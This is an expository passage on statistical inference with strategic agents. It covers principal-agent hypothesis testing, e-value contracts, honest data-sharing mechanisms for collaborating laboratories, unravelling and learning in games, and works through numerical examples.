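*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. A company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

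A larger trial that never missed an effective drug would lower this only to 50% if it still approved 5% of ineffective ones. The regulator could use the extra data to demand stronger evidence, but how strong that evidence needs to be depends on what the company stands to gain.

### What a decision to take part reveals

A claimant that has to pay for its own test reveals something by paying. Suppose passing a test pays 100, taking part costs 10, and a false claim passes 5% of the time. The claimant gives its claim a probability *q* of being false, which the tester does not know. The tester can still limit the probability that a passed claim is false:

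1. The claimant takes part only if it expects at least to break even. Its overall chance of passing must therefore be at least 10/100, or 10%.
2. A true claim passes at most 100% of the time, so the overall chance is at most (1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*. This reaches 10% only if *q* is at most 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%.
3. The probability that the claim is false and passes is 0.05*q*, which is at most 4.7%.
4. The probability that a passed claim is false is the figure in step 3 divided by the chance of passing. It is therefore at most 4.7/10, or 47%.

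In general, the limit is τ(*R* − *C*)/((1 − τ)*C*), where τ is the rate at which false claims pass, *R* is the payoff and *C* is the cost.

| Cost of taking part | Highest probability of being false before the test | Highest probability of being false after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 47% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 21% |
| 50 | 52.6% | 5% |

The test is the same in every row. At a cost of 5 or less, even a claimant that knows its claim is false can afford to take part, so passing the test doesn't guarantee anything about the claim.

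Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, derived a simpler limit, τ*R*/*C*, which leaves out step 2. It gives 50% at a cost of 10 and 10% at a cost of 50. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, derived the sharper limit. They also proved that a tester who knows how often true claims pass can use a slightly lower limit that cannot be improved. If true claims pass 80% of the time, this limit is 46.7% at a cost of 10 and 4% at a cost of 50.

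The derivation assumes the claimant's probability *q* is sound, but an overconfident claimant might take part with a hopeless claim. Bates and colleagues therefore proved a version that does not depend on claimants' beliefs. If a group of claimants does not lose money overall, at a cost of 10 it can expect at least one true pass for every false one. The tester can check this condition from the claimants' profits. Risk-averse claimants do not weaken the limit, because they want better odds before they pay.

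The 2023 paper applied the simple limit to drug trials that cost $50 million in total. If the regulator requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval. At most 1.25% of approved drugs worth $1 billion would then be ineffective, and at most 12.5% of those worth $10 billion. For drugs worth $100 billion, the method gives no limit. The model assumes that an ineffective drug earns as much as an effective one, although in practice lawsuits and reluctant insurers would reduce the ineffective drug's earnings.

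An agent in a learning network could use the same reasoning if it knew what a peer had paid and stood to gain, and if the peer could not alter the test data. The result is an upper limit, not a calibrated probability, so an agent that reported 47% as its own belief would be too pessimistic about most claims.

### Contracts that make false claims unprofitable

The tester can also choose the payoffs. In the 2022 model, it offers a menu of contracts. The claimant picks one, pays the cost *C* of an experiment and then receives an amount that depends on the data. The menu resists gaming if no contract pays more than *C* on average when the claim is false.

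Bates and colleagues proved that a menu resists gaming exactly when each payoff divided by *C* is an *e-value*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, that the claim is false) is true. If a contract pays at most *C* on average for a false claim, its payoff divided by *C* is non-negative and averages at most 1, so it is an e-value. Conversely, multiplying any e-value by *C* gives a payoff that averages at most *C* for a false claim.

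Suppose the experiment costs 10 and produces a *p-value*, which is the probability that a false claim would give evidence at least this strong. The tester could offer any of these contracts:

- 200 if the p-value is below 5%
- 1,000 if it is below 1%
- 5 divided by the square root of the p-value, which pays 10 for a p-value of 0.25 and 50 for a p-value of 0.01

Each contract pays 10 on average if the claim is false, so a dishonest claimant gains nothing by choosing among them. A contract that pays 100 for a p-value below 5% is also safe, since it pays only 5 on average when the claim is false. But if the experiment cost 4, someone making a false claim would gain 1 on average from the same contract.

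The result extends to experiments that run in stages. The quantity behind the confidence sequence starts at 1 and keeps an expected value of 1 at the true level, so it is an e-value whenever the claimant stops collecting data. If the payoff is proportional to this quantity, the claimant gains nothing on average by collecting data until the result looks good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) derives the best strategy for a claimant that experiments in stages.

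Bates and colleagues also proved that menus built from e-values give the tester the best worst-case result. If one kind of false claim were profitable, nearly all claims might be of that kind, and the tester would do better to offer no contracts.

Resisting gaming is a weaker guarantee than limiting the share of passed claims that are false. The theorem assumes that claimants know whether their claims are true. Suppose the payoff is 100, the cost is 10 and false claims pass 10% of the time. This contract is safe because a false claim only breaks even on average. But if true claims always pass, a claimant that is 99% sure its claim is false would still take part, and about 91% of the passed claims from such claimants would be false. For an all-or-nothing contract, the average e-value of a false claim is τ*R*/*C*, which is also the simple limit. Here it is 1, so the limit is a useless 100%.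 To limit the false share of passed claims to 5%, a tester must choose a contract whose e-value averages 0.05 for a false claim.

The tester can also try to learn the claimant's probability directly. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies menus with a separate contract for each probability that a claimant might report. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), suitable menus lead claimants to reveal their true probability, and the tester then does as well as if it had already known that probability.

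Such menus are related to *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters the highest expected payment for reporting what they believe. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster that believes the event has a 70% chance expects a payment of 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.75 if it reports 90%. But a scoring rule needs a known outcome, and the laboratories never learn the true pollutant level.

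### Checking each agent's data against the others'

The laboratories can use each other's data in place of the truth. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) studied agents that pay for each measurement and want an accurate estimate of one shared mean. An agent's loss is its expected squared error plus its measurement costs.

Suppose a measurement costs 0.16. A laboratory on its own does best with 25 measurements, which give a squared error of 4 and cost 4, for a total loss of 8. If four laboratories pool their data, they do best with 50 measurements in total, which cuts each laboratory's loss to 4. But a laboratory that takes no measurements while the others take their share has a loss of 2.67.

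The laboratories stop gaining from taking fewer measurements only when the total has fallen to 25. Each then has the same ±3.92 interval as if it worked alone, but at a lower cost. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

Requiring a minimum number of measurements would not help, because a laboratory could invent them and remove them from its own calculation afterwards. The mechanism of Chen and colleagues therefore makes the quality of what an agent receives depend on what it sends. With four agents or fewer, it simply returns everyone's data. Suppose there are 25 laboratories instead, each asked for 5 measurements. For laboratory A, the server does the following:

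1. It draws 5 measurements at random from the other laboratories' 120 as a comparison set.
2. It computes the difference between A's average and the average of the comparison set.
3. It adds random noise to each of the other 115 measurements. The noise has a standard deviation of α times this difference, where α is a number fixed in advance, about 2.66 here.
4. It sends A the clean comparison set, the noisy measurements and the size of the noise.

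A then averages all the data, giving the noisy measurements less weight.

If A takes only one measurement, it saves 0.64 in costs. But its average will probably be further from the comparison set, so the server adds more noise, and A's expected squared error rises from 2.15 to 4.30.

Chen and colleagues proved that collecting the recommended amount, reporting it truthfully and using the weighted average is a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent is worse off than it would be alone, and the total loss is at most twice the lowest possible. In this example, each laboratory's loss is 2.95, compared with 8 alone and 1.60 if everyone could be trusted. Most of the difference between 1.60 and 2.95 arises because the server reduces accuracy to keep the laboratories honest.

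A's interval is valid at this equilibrium. When both sets contain five normally distributed measurements, the average of their means is independent of the difference between the means, so the noise, which the difference determines, does not bias the estimate. A can compute the right width because the server reveals the size of the noise.

| Difference between A's average and the comparison set | Standard deviation of added noise | A's 95% interval |
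|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | ±2.19 |
| 6 | 16 | ±3.01 |
| 12 | 32 | ±4.35 |

Two honest sets of five typically differ by 6.3, so A is often penalised for bad luck. The validity also depends on the others' honesty, which the theorem shows is rational but does not guarantee. Truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium either. Chen and colleagues note that all agents could add the same constant to their data and subtract it from their final estimates. Their own intervals would be right, but an outsider that used the reports without subtracting the constant would be off by that amount.

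### Agents with different costs

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this to agents that have different costs and want to estimate several quantities. The cheapest plan gives all the work for a quantity to the agent with the lowest cost. If laboratory A took all 50 measurements for the four laboratories, its loss would be 10, compared with 8 if it worked alone. Clinton and colleagues therefore aim for the lowest total loss that leaves no agent worse off than on its own.

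A second difficulty arises when one agent supplies most of the data, because the server then has too little from the others to check it against. The mechanism therefore has some agents with higher costs collect more than they would under the efficient plan. Agents that would do nearly as well alone get an estimate of that quantity based only on their own data.

The result is again a Nash equilibrium in which agents collect the requested amounts and report truthfully, and no agent is worse off than it would be alone. If sharing each quantity according to the plan is better for everyone than working alone, the total loss is at most 8 times the target. Otherwise, it can be up to √*m* times the target for *m* agents. Clinton and colleagues proved that no mechanism can avoid a gap that grows this fast in the worst case.

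They also proved that any mechanism that makes honesty an agent's best choice, whatever the others do, leaves every agent with at least half of the loss it would have alone. For the laboratories, that is a loss of at least 4, even if thousands join. An efficient mechanism can therefore guarantee that honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too.

The server in this version returns a finished estimate without the size of the noise, so an agent cannot adjust its interval to the data it received and can only use the typical error. In the example with 25 laboratories, that would mean reporting about ±2.9 every time. This interval contains the true level about 94% of the time overall, but about 99.9% when the server added no noise and less than 80% when it added a lot.

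### Peers that gain from each other's mistakes

The agents discussed so far care only about their own accuracy and costs. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that also gain when their competitors' estimates are poor. Each firm sends its average to a server, and may first add noise to it or shift it. The server returns the mean of all the reports. A firm's reward is the average squared error of the other firms minus a multiple of its own.

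Suppose laboratory D adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 to its report. Since D knows the noise, it can subtract a quarter of it from the returned mean and keep a valid interval of ±1.96. The other three laboratories' errors now have a variance of 5 instead of 1, and their ±1.96 intervals contain the true level only 62% of the time. D could add more noise and do more damage without making its own interval any less accurate. Every laboratory has the same incentive, so the sensible response for each is to ignore the returned mean. Each then has a valid interval of ±3.92 and gains nothing from the collaboration.

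Dorner and colleagues' first remedy is side payments. Suppose each laboratory pays 0.1 times the squared difference between its report and the average of the other three. D's noise raises its expected payment by 6.4, while the others' average squared error rises by only 4, so D gains nothing by adding noise if each unit of that error adds one unit to its reward. The payments cancel out on average when everyone is honest, so they don't discourage participation. In the second remedy, which applies to estimating a mean, no money changes hands, and the server returns noisier estimates to players it suspects of cheating.

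With either payments or noisy returns, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and its accuracy is close to that of full cooperation. With payments, the returned mean is an ordinary average of honest reports, so the usual interval is valid for the network's mean. With noisy returns, a player would have to account for the noise in its interval. The theorems concern squared error and do not establish the coverage of any interval.

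### When good contributors leave

Chen and colleagues assume that everyone knows how precise a measurement is. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024), from the OCEAN project, examines what happens when each agent alone knows the quality of its data. It shows that the collaboration can unravel completely if a network asks agents to declare the quality of their data and then applies the plan that would be best if the declarations were true.

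Suppose the four laboratories' averages have standard errors of 2, 3, 4.5 and 8. If everyone knew these, they could weight the averages by precision and get a combined standard error of 1.53, lower than any laboratory's own. But if the network also gives a small reward for declaring high precision, all four declare the same high precision, and the network has to weight them equally.

| Laboratories still taking part | Standard error of the equal average | Who leaves |
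|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5 and 8 | 2.47 | The laboratory with 2 |
| 3, 4.5 and 8 | 3.22 | The laboratory with 3 |
| 4.5 and 8 | 4.59 | The laboratory with 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | – |

Each departure makes the average worse for those who remain, until only the worst laboratory is left. Before anyone leaves, the members' intervals are also wrong. If all four declare a standard error of 2, the network reports an interval of ±1.96, which contains the true level only 57% of the time. After the collaboration collapses, each laboratory has a valid interval from its own data but has lost the benefit of sharing.

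The paper offers ways to prevent unravelling. The example matters to an agent deciding how far to trust a network, because the members that stay are not a random selection of those invited. The ones with the best data have the strongest reason to leave.

### When peers are learning too

An agent's peers may also change their behaviour as they learn. More data still helps if what they learn about does not depend on anyone's actions. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) studies players such as firms that set prices while each knows only its own costs. After every round, all the costs become public and each firm updates its belief about how costs are distributed.

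Tao and Xu proved that even if the firms start with different priors, their strategies converge to those they would choose if they knew the true distribution. If a rival's costs are low in 30% of rounds, then after 100 rounds a firm can estimate this share with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. It still does not know whether the rival's costs are low in the current round, and observing more rounds will not change that.

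Learning is harder when each agent's actions change what the others observe. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies firms that see the market price and their own output but do not know that they have competitors. In a simplified version, the price is 100 minus the total output of two firms, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and production costs nothing. If the second firm makes 30 units, the first concludes that the price is 70 minus its own output. This is a wrong description of the market, but it predicts the price accurately as long as the second firm's output stays at 30.

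The first firm therefore makes 35 units and expects a price of 35. The second firm learns from the new prices and raises its output to 32.5, so the average price is 32.5. The first firm's 95% interval of ±1.96 around 35 now contains the price 29% of the time. After both firms adjust once more, coverage is about 90%, and it approaches 95% as each firm's output approaches 33.3.

These are the outputs that fully informed firms would choose at the Nash equilibrium. Chu and colleagues proved that, in a much more general model, learning leads firms to the equilibrium if it is stable enough, although no firm ever identifies the true market. At best, the error in a firm's strategy shrinks as *t*^(−1/4), where *t* is the number of periods, so halving it takes 16 times as many periods. In simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, the firms' strategies sometimes kept oscillating. Publishing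 the market's total output made learning much faster.

At equilibrium, each firm's forecasts are calibrated, but only for the way the firms currently behave. The first firm's model implies that if it raised its output to 50, the price would be 16.7. That would be right at first, but the second firm would then learn to cut its output to 25, and the price would settle at 25. An agent cannot infer from a record of accurate forecasts how its peers will respond if it does something new.

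Dudebout and Shamma introduced the *empirical evidence equilibrium*, which is based on this limited kind of calibration. Each agent sees only some signals from its environment and predicts the next one from a simple memory, such as the last signal. At equilibrium, every agent acts optimally according to its own model, and each model matches the long-run frequencies of the signals that all the agents' actions produce. Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) study when learning agents reach this equilibrium in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*.

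An agent can satisfy this condition and still understand its environment poorly. Suppose traffic on a road repeats a cycle of two busy days and one quiet day. An agent that remembers only yesterday learns that half of busy days are followed by another busy day. Its 50% forecast after a busy day is calibrated, but an agent that remembered two days could predict every day exactly.

Hamed and colleagues proved that agents reach such an equilibrium by repeatedly updating their models and strategies, provided that one exists, each agent's best action is clearly better than its alternatives, and the agents' actions affect the environment weakly enough. When the effect is stronger, each new strategy can change the frequencies that the other agents have just learned, and their models may never settle. An agent's past coverage then reflects how its peers used to behave and may not hold for their next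 actions.
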